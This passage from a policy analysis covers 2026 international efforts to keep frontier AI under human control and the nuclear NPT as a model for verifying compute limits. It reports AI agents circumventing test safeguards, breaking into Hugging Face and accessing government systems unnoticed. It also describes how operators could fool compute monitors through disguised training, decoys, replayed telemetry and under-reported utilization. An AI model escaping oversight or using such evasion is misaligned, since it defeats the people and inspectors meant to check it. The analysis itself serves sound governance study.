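On the other side, some in the party thought strict rules would drive frontier companies away, and AI companies objected to the copyright position. Albanese had addressed such concerns in July, saying that trying to legislate for every risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". He also argued that a single set of national rules would attract investors by making approvals faster and more predictable. Charlton put the government's case more strongly, telling Middleton that safety and opportunity are "fused", and that Australia would "succeed in both or succeed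 in neither".

He is probably right that distrust could block data centres, because local residents can object to them. His argument is weaker for frontier safety. A company can earn a great deal in Australia while taking risks that few Australians hear about, as OpenAI's three-month delay in reporting the Medicare intrusion suggests. Growth does not automatically make frontier AI safer, so the regulator will have to be willing to lose some investment for the sake of safety.

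### Which measures match the call abroad

Albanese's call in September was about keeping humans in control of AI, but the measures he had described in July dealt with electricity, water, jobs and culture, and would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control. Those are proper subjects for a national government, and his emphasis on them was no sign of bad faith. The domestic measure closest to his September call was the proposal for companies that train large models in Australia, which was still out for consultation at the time.

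The November safeguards brought Albanese's domestic policy much closer to his message abroad. Independent evaluation and rapid reporting resemble the first step of Amodei's plan, except that a regulator could enforce them. They could also help prevent biological misuse if evaluators test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but the announcement did not mention biology. The clearest measure on biological misuse is older and does not bind companies. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group of government agencies on synthetic biology and AI, according to *Keep Australians safe*, part of the Australian Government's National AI Plan.

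In July Albanese had also given a reason why domestic rules would never be enough. He told an audience in Sydney that no government could "press pause" on AI, and that trying to would mean losing access to the benefits while "leaving ourselves open to risks created elsewhere".

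## The joint statement by more than 20 leaders

Two days after his remarks in California, Albanese signed a more detailed appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which went online on 21 September. It is about 240 words long and has 22 signatories. The leaders address AI companies, governments and the members of the UN. They do not mention the United States or China, so the statement does not repeat Albanese's call for the two countries to cooperate.

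### How Norway and Finland started it

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb started the initiative. Støre was in close contact with other leaders by 16 September, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) ("AI warnings have made Støre phone abroad"). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said that they were losing control of what they made.

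Støre recruited at least some of the signatories by text message. Mark Carney, the Prime Minister of Canada, replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) attributes this account to Støre. The statement was published nine days after Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier. That left little time for more than 20 governments to agree on details, which probably explains why much of the wording is general.

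Australia's part in the drafting was probably small. The President of the Republic of Finland's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) ("President Stubb and the Norwegian Prime Minister"), credits only Stubb and Støre with the initiative. Albanese's name comes fourth because the list runs almost alphabetically by country after the Norwegian and Finnish names. He had joined the statement before it was published, and he evidently knew it was coming when he told reporters in California that statements would emerge that week.

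### The dangers and the principle

After two sentences on the benefits of AI, the leaders turn to "serious risks to safety and security". Their one concrete example is that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This matches the Hugging Face break-in almost step by step, although the leaders name no company. It is the strongest sentence in the statement because OpenAI had already confirmed the facts, so nobody could dismiss it as a prediction.

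The leaders name few other dangers. They do not mention biological weapons, military AI, unemployment or human extinction. A longer list would have given each government more to object to.

The leaders also warn, citing leading scientists and executives, that AI may develop faster than people can learn to manage its risks, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. Støre went a little further at the launch, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control. Stubb's view is less clear because his launch quotation exists in two versions. In the Finnish press release, he lists three options: compete, cooperate or withdraw. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) quotes a Norwegian version in which the third option is to slow development. Stubb chooses cooperation in both, so in the Norwegian version he prefers it to the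 slowdown that Amodei had asked for.

The central principle is that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control", terms the leaders do not define. In ordinary usage, people direct a system when they set its goals, oversee it when they can see what it is doing, and control it when they can correct or stop it. One can fail without the others. For example, OpenAI could still shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, but its oversight of them had already failed. The leaders add that countries must develop and use AI in line with international law, but they do not name a treaty.

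### What they ask of companies

The statement's most specific request is that companies write "transparent safety protocols", which include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and that qualified evaluators get enough access to assess the risks. An outsider could often tell whether a company had met this request. For example, a company would not have met it if it released a frontier model without letting any outside evaluator examine it.

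"Mandatory" is a strange word here. A company can make a test mandatory for its own staff, but only a government can impose a legal duty, and the leaders mention standards rather than laws in their request to governments. A developer and an evaluator may also disagree about how much access is "sufficient".

The larger weakness is the word "deployment", which raises the same problem as Albanese's "rollout". A company could test every product before launch, as the leaders ask, and still have a prototype cause the kind of accident they describe a few lines earlier. Independent evaluation might cover prototypes, but the leaders do not make this clear.

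### What they ask of governments

The leaders call on governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate common standards", which almost any progress would satisfy. Their request to share reports of serious safety incidents is more definite, and Australia had a direct interest in it after OpenAI's delay over the Medicare intrusion. Other governments could have used an early report to check their own health portals, for example. The leaders do not say what makes an incident serious, how quickly a government should report it or who should receive the report.

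The leaders raise concerns about poorer countries twice. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they want countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. These goals are different, since expertise would help Kenya, a signatory, judge whether a model is safe to use in its hospitals but would not make the model cheaper or give Kenya the chips to run it. The leaders promise no money for either. Their concern is still sensible, because rules written mainly in rich countries could make AI more expensive or keep the best models in those countries.

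### What they ask of the UN

The third request is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. The leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. A threshold is an agreed level of ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Governments would have to meet once a model reached that level, but the leaders do not say what governments would do then.

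Press summaries made the proposed institution sound stronger than it is. The NTB fact box that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduce says the institution would summon states that cross the limits, which implies that the states are offenders. In the English text, the thresholds concern what AI can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that the institution would "verify compliance", but the leaders wrote only that it should enable verification. It might do that by training inspectors or agreeing on methods, and leave the inspections to others.

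UN members could satisfy this request by holding one meeting and deciding not to create an institution. Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has his own version of the idea, a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

### Who signed, and who did not

The 22 signatories, grouped by region, are:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Jonas Gahr Støre (Prime Minister of Norway), Petteri Orpo (Prime Minister of Finland), Alexander Stubb (President of Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Prime Minister of Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Prime Minister of Iceland), Kristen Michal (Prime Minister of Estonia) and Edgars Rinkēvičs (President of Latvia).
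- **Rest of Europe:** Friedrich Merz (Chancellor of Germany), Micheál Martin (Prime Minister of Ireland), Rob Jetten (Prime Minister of the Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Prime Minister of Spain), Maia Sandu (President of Moldova) and Ursula von der Leyen (President of the European Commission).
- **Türkiye, the Gulf and Central Asia:** Hakan Fidan (Foreign Minister of Türkiye), Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Foreign Minister of Bahrain), Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (Deputy Prime Minister and Foreign Minister of the United Arab Emirates) and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (President of Kazakhstan).
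- **Asia-Pacific:** Anthony Albanese (Prime Minister of Australia) and Lawrence Wong (Prime Minister of Singapore).
- **Africa:** William Ruto (President of Kenya) and Cyril Ramaphosa (President of South Africa).
- **North America:** Mark Carney (Prime Minister of Canada).

The leaders represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc gives 21 countries and the Commission, probably because Finland has two names on the list. More than half of the countries are European, and none is in Latin America or South Asia.

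None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Russia) signed the statement. Any of them could veto a council resolution on AI. Japan and India did not sign either, nor did South Korea, which ranked third for notable AI models in 2025. Some signatories, such as Canada and Germany, have some AI industry of their own, but no signatory's companies lead the field.

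A leader's absence from the statement does not necessarily mean disagreement with it. France had asked the Security Council to take up AI, and President Emmanuel Macron was discussing regulation with Carney at about the time Støre was gathering names. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's coming presidency of the G20. Macron and Burnham may each have preferred to lead their own initiative. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN, while the United States opposed global controls. To explain the American position, Støre said he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered.

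The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse.

### A comparison with Bletchley

The statement is not binding. The leaders use the words "welcome" and "call for", but they do not commit their governments to any specific action by any date, and they set no penalties. Ignoring the statement might still embarrass a government if one of its ministers had signed it.

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was not binding either. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it at an AI safety summit in England. The United States and China both signed, as did Britain, France, Japan, India and Australia. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to study the risks together and to keep talking, while each country developed its own policies.

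The 2026 statement has fewer signatories than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, but it calls for mandatory testing before deployment and an institution that could enable verification, which Bletchley did not. The 2026 leaders could also point to something that had already happened, while the Bletchley governments were mostly describing possibilities. Bletchley was closer to what Albanese was asking for in that both the United States and China signed it, partly because it required so little of them.

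Great-power support for such declarations had already weakened before 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while China signed, as did Australia, India and Japan (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Both the United States and China had signed the Bletchley declaration, but neither signed the 2026 statement. The comparison is a little unfair to Støre and Stubb, because they gathered names within days, whereas the summit hosts had months to negotiate.

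### How people replied

On the day of the launch, a radio presenter asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He more or less accepted the doubt behind the question, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the risks of advanced AI, wanted something stronger. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN that week on the institute's behalf, but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions". Four days later its policy director, Brakel (2026), replied directly to the statement in *We must pressure AI companies*, calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.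 The leaders had not mentioned it, although Amodei had given it as his first reason for slowing down. Brakel's proposal is more specific than anything in the statement, and would have been much harder for 20 governments to sign within two weeks.

On 23 September the heads of several AI companies went to the UN and asked for regulation, and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. Six days later, however, company executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and Trump signed it too. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026).

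An audit overseen by a company's board is much less independent than the evaluation the leaders had requested. It might still catch some problems if the board hires good people and listens to them, but the board also has an interest in releasing the next model on time. In late September OpenAI also admitted that its agents had accessed the websites of two federal agencies, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to Görgen, the company had not noticed. No reporting system can pass on an incident that the developer has missed, so shared reporting depends on better monitoring inside the companies.

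### The follow-up in Paris

The main follow-up came on 9 November, when Macron hosted talks on AI safety with about 50 people, many of them by video. The talks produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement by name as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. If the Dutch list is right, three of the six notable absentees from September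 have since signed a related text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Australia is on neither list.

| Subject | Statement of 21 September | Paris text of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Independent, with sufficient access | Developers to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
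| Unreleased models | No explicit mention | Developers to be able to shut models down during training and internal use |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
| Help for other countries | Access to expertise and evaluation in all regions | A public repository for evaluation tools and results |
| New international institution | UN members to explore one | No mention |

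The biggest improvement is the promise on shutdown mechanisms, because it covers prototypes that the September wording may have missed. The Paris signatories also named more dangers, including chemical and biological misuse and the removal of safeguards from models that anyone can download. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help people in Coxon's position speak up without resigning first.

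Companies themselves made promises in Paris, whereas in September politicians had only made requests of them. But the companies can still decide when outside evaluation is "appropriate", and the text sets no common limit beyond which a model is too dangerous to train or release. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth, Stanciuc reported. That seems right for the developers' promises, which carry no penalty if broken. The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, a promise that could matter more as countries pass laws.

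Australia had not signed the statement but was moving in the same direction. On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, Albanese announced planned standards for frontier AI companies. If Parliament passes them, they will make much of what he asked of companies in September legally binding in Australia.

Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to explore closer cooperation between their AI bodies on security, testing and evaluation. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not refer to the September statement and expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. Micaelsen signed it for Norway. Such cooperation could produce common testing methods without a new treaty, but Britain and Norway were already close allies, and the agreement does not involve the United States or China, the two countries Albanese wanted to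 work together.

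## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI

Albanese may have mentioned the NPT only as an illustration, but AI policy researchers have taken the comparison seriously for years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the NPT, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The NPT offers many lessons about counting and inspection. It is a less obvious guide to an agreement between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, because its compulsory inspections apply only to countries without them.

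### The bargain and the inspectors

The treaty sorts its members by date. A country that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, which means the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. These are the main obligations in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text from the UN's disarmament office:

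- **Article I:** the five nuclear-weapon states do not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to make them.
- **Article II:** the other members do not make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** the other members accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and nobody exports nuclear material to them without it.
- **Article IV:** every member may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology help the rest.
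- **Article VI:** every member negotiates in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Article VI is the loosest of these promises. It sets no deadline and gives no inspector the job of checking progress.

The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty, and much of its work resembles an audit. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the country's records with their own measurements, and between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

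The IAEA measures missing material against a "significant quantity", the amount from which it cannot rule out that somebody could build a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Inspectors use this amount to judge how exact their accounts have to be, since a large plant may handle tonnes of material. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, the agency has generally aimed to detect a loss within about a month.

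### A mixed record

The treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has 191 parties and is usually credited with keeping the number of nuclear powers lower than it might have been. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without violating the treaty because they never joined it, although Israel has never confirmed its arsenal.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Africa Portal (2023) notes that it is unclear whether North Korea ever formally withdrew on those terms. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the consequences of leaving as limited. That understates many years of UN sanctions, although they did not stop the programme.

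Iraq is the more worrying precedent for AI inspections. It stayed in the treaty while running a secret weapons programme that came to light only in 1991. The IAEA is very good at counting what a country has declared but much worse at finding undeclared work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that inspectors learned of hidden work in both Iraq and Iran partly through intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

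Disarmament has been the least successful part of the treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expresses doubt that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era can return now that there are three nuclear "peers". A government that proposes an NPT for AI is therefore proposing an agreement modelled on one that many non-nuclear members think the nuclear states have not kept.

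### Translating the treaty

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and carry out inspections, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement". Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips. New chips make old ones obsolete within a few years, so a country could not escape the rule for long by stockpiling.

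Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) until it is safe. Their draft agreement would put the United States and China jointly in charge, each with a veto.

| Question | NPT | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | 191 parties, with fewer duties for five of them | Probably US allies first, without China | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible |
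| What do inspectors count? | Plutonium and uranium | Advanced chips and very large training runs | Clusters of more than 16 top-end chips, and the compute in each training run |
| Who inspects? | The IAEA | A new international agency | A new technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors |
| What do other countries get? | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Advanced chips and a share in the benefits of AI | Continued use of chips and existing AI |

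*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the treaty as offering conditional access, in which a country gets the technology if it accepts the checks. Both proposals copy this arrangement. It could work on a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which wants many chips but does not make them. Conditional access offers Australia less, because Australia can already buy American chips. Australia's main gain would be safety from the AI that other countries build.

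The NPT is a poor model for limiting American and Chinese AI because the five nuclear-weapon states, which include both countries, let the IAEA inspect only civilian sites of their own choosing. An AI treaty with the same rules would subject countries such as Australia and Kenya to inspection but exempt the main American and Chinese laboratories. The agreements under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other are a better model for what Albanese wanted. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's former production sites for up to thirteen years, and the 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. An NPT-like agreement would make more sense as a second stage, after Washington and Beijing had accepted limits themselves, to stop dangerous development from moving to third countries.

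Taiwan would need to be included in either stage, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets IAEA inspectors in under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### Counting compute

The usual candidate for AI's plutonium is compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The total for a training run is the number of chips, times their top speed, times the share of that speed they actually reach, times the number of seconds. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of an Nvidia H100. The chips run at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

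100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The result is three times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. It is 300 times the limit in the MIRI draft, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². The data centre in the example would pass the approval threshold in about four minutes and the prohibition threshold in about seven hours.

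An inspector could tell from the number alone that this was a frontier-scale project rather than a university experiment, but would learn more by comparing it with what the operator has declared. If the chips were busy for all 90 days and the operator reports a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the computation is unaccounted for. That third may have been ordinary use by customers or the training of a second, secret model.

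The weak point of the calculation is the 40% figure for chip utilization. An operator that reached 40% but reported 30% can hide nearly 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost eighty times MIRI's limit for a training run. Inspectors would need their own, very precise measurements of utilization.

Even a perfect count would miss a lot, mainly because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁶ FLOP next year, and within MIRI's limit in a little over five years. Eight kilograms of plutonium is still as dangerous as it was in 1970, whereas a fixed limit on FLOP gets weaker every year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that no fixed limit can hold forever. They think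 verification can be used to monitor the newest abilities while governments and companies prepare defences against them.

Developers can also split a training run among many small sites, which loses some efficiency but makes the run somewhat easier to hide. A hall with 100,000 H100 chips is very hard to hide because it needs well over 100 megawatts, several times the 30-megawatt threshold in Australia's proposed data-centre standards. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

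Open weights, the published numbers that make up a trained model, fall outside the count because users can run the model without training anything. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft acknowledges that nobody can stop people from using these models, and limits only how much more training the models may receive.

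Similarly, a thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training while using almost no compute. Copying leaves the original weights in place, whereas stolen plutonium would be missing from its store.

Finally, counting compute does not show how a model will behave. Inspectors could have used a count to learn that OpenAI was training a large prototype, but not to predict that the prototype would break into Hugging Face during a test.

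### What inspectors could check now, and what needs years

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of compute match the operator's description and follow the rules, and they must check that no large undeclared uses exist. The researchers propose six largely independent layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could catch violations on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

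| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its own activity | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
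| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Each country gathers its own evidence | Usable now, but hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that are ready all depend on people, who were also how inspectors learned about Iraq. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, and every extra person makes a secret harder to keep. However, while Coxon could expect at most an argument for criticising Anthropic on X, an engineer who spoke out about a classified government project in China or the United States would risk prison.

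Secrecy is also an obstacle for the technical layers, because no company wants a foreign inspector to see its weights or code. One answer is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. An inspector could learn that a model had passed a test without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable attacker could hack current versions of the technology.

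Research on sensors advanced in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise AI training that the operator was trying to disguise. Two teams soon reported such tests. In June, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that the chips report about themselves. The method averaged 98% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise but only 43% on the hardest. Its larger weakness is that the operator's software supplies the readings, so an operator determined to cheat could replay old ones.

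In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained AI models, ran finished models or did unrelated work. A classifier distinguished these three activities with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Training has a recognisable rhythm because the chip regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the model.

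They then tried to fool the classifier with four disguises. Without having seen a disguise before, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to a model with a lot of ordinary use, and the classifier caught it in 48–88% of cases, or at least 98% with an extra rule. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a developer who escaped detection would still lose time. But the tests ran on one chip, with models much smaller than those at the frontier. The method also needs physical access to the hardware, and probably inspectors on site all the time.

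A month later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) exposed a different weakness. It describes five workloads that were not AI training but had a similar rhythm, and three detection rules misclassified each of them as training at least 97% of the time. One of these decoys ran the full training process and discarded the result. Although a cheat would mainly want to make training look innocent, decoys could still flood inspectors with false alarms and give every guilty operator an excuse. Power readings can therefore justify visiting a data centre, but they are weak grounds for accusing its owner. A proposal from other researchers, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust thousands of separate chips.

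The MIRI draft relies on verification methods that already exist. Within 120 days, every country would have to move all clusters of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Inspectors would have continuous access, and any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The drafters estimate that secure monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away. They hope that once it works, engineers could add it to existing chips in another year or two, and the inspectors could do less.

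MIRI's plan does more than most to address the problem of better algorithms, but its restrictions are severe. Besides limiting compute, it would ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. Its limit on training compute is so low that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used three times the permitted amount. To check compliance with the research ban, the plan relies largely on interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people able to do such work. That looked more practical in 2025 than it does now that AI systems do much of the research themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest starting with transparency and small steps to build confidence.

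### The objections

Critics of the nuclear comparison most often object that AI is software, which people can copy for free and hide on a disk. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model, but that making one takes huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and specialised chips. The supply of those chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Each nuclear item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. His reply is convincing for future frontier models, but it doesn't address existing ones whose weights have been published or stolen.

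The second problem is that private companies lead AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. But governments have plenty of experience inspecting companies. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bound the American chemical industry to it, and the country's nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. The difficulty is more political than legal. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspectors. AI companies' secrets are at least as valuable as the pharmaceutical industry's.

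Civil and military uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5% uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs about 90%, so an inspector can measure the difference. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an army, and no instrument can distinguish the two uses. One of the works in Hatz's review suggests designing permitted and forbidden systems so that inspectors can tell them apart. A limit on compute wouldn't require this distinction, because it would apply to every large training run whatever its purpose. However, the American and Chinese armed forces would have to accept both the limit and the inspectors, and the five nuclear powers never accepted that much under the NPT.

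The objection to an NPT for AI most likely to matter in Beijing is that the 1968 treaty fixed an unequal order. Hatz describes an earlier attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to preserve American dominance. On one reading, the NPT succeeded later because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both gained from keeping the bomb away from everyone else. The United States and China have not reached that point with AI. While America leads, China would see a freeze at present levels much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to keep America ahead.

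Belfield answers that chip exports are already unequal, and that American controls cut countries off while his agreement would show them how to regain access. This is a fair reply in the case of Saudi Arabia, but a weaker one in the case of China, which he expects to remain outside the agreement at first.

Nuclear inspections also took a long time to set up, even though the atomic bombing of Hiroshima convinced governments of the danger in a day. The IAEA did not have its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. AI has caused no comparable catastrophe, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. Belfield hopes that tests of dangerous abilities will persuade governments without one. Hatz argues more modestly that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because negotiators can learn from it which arrangements will not work for AI.

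### Could Australia supply the inspectors?

A week after the joint statement, an article in the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argued that Australia should build the tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement. An inspector from a country with frontier laboratories might be lenient with them or steal a rival's methods. Australia has no such laboratories to protect or frontier programme that could use the secrets. The article admits that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes that Australia contribute to an international body rather than act as the sole verifier.

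Its main precedent is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. When one country blocked the text in negotiations that required consensus, Australia took the draft straight to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. They detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and test the air for radioactive particles.

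The nuclear test-ban treaty is a better precedent for monitoring than for diplomacy. After thirty years it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it. Its monitoring network works anyway and detected North Korea's tests. Australia could reasonably hope to repeat that with AI by having monitoring tools ready before governments reach a political agreement.

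Australia already has some of what it would need to develop verification for AI. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office handles the country's nuclear and chemical obligations and researches new ways to verify them. The AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations, but no mandate for verification. The two bodies are not connected, and the Lowy Institute article recommends that the government fund a research programme to link them. Researchers could test their methods under real conditions in Australia's 160 data centres and the 90 more in development. The article suggests voluntary pilots, with instruments installed during construction.

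That is a sensible and fairly inexpensive idea, and research published since makes it more urgent. The early results on power monitoring that the article cites are Gargiulo and Kulp's, from a single chip. Nobody yet knows how well the method works in a hall full of chips serving thousands of customers, or how many decoys an inspector there would face. Australia could find out in its own data centres without waiting for the US or China, if the owners agreed. Sending Australian inspectors to Texas or Inner Mongolia would require the consent of the US and Chinese governments, which Albanese was trying to persuade.

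## The UN General Assembly debate and Trump's rejection of global controls

Albanese had told *Insiders* that leaders in New York would discuss an international framework for AI. Nobody presented a draft of one in the speeches that news agencies reported that week. The UN already had two small bodies working on AI. Anything further was still only an idea, and each speaker described it differently.

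| Who | What they wanted | What existed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | US–China talks like those between the superpowers in the Cold War | Early discussion of a US–China channel for AI concerns |
| Andy Burnham, British Prime Minister | A single set of global principles and standards | A plan to pursue "AI for good" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
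| Signatories of the joint statement | A possible new institution within the UN | A request to explore it |
| Albanese | Common standards and guardrails, especially for children | National laws and plans |

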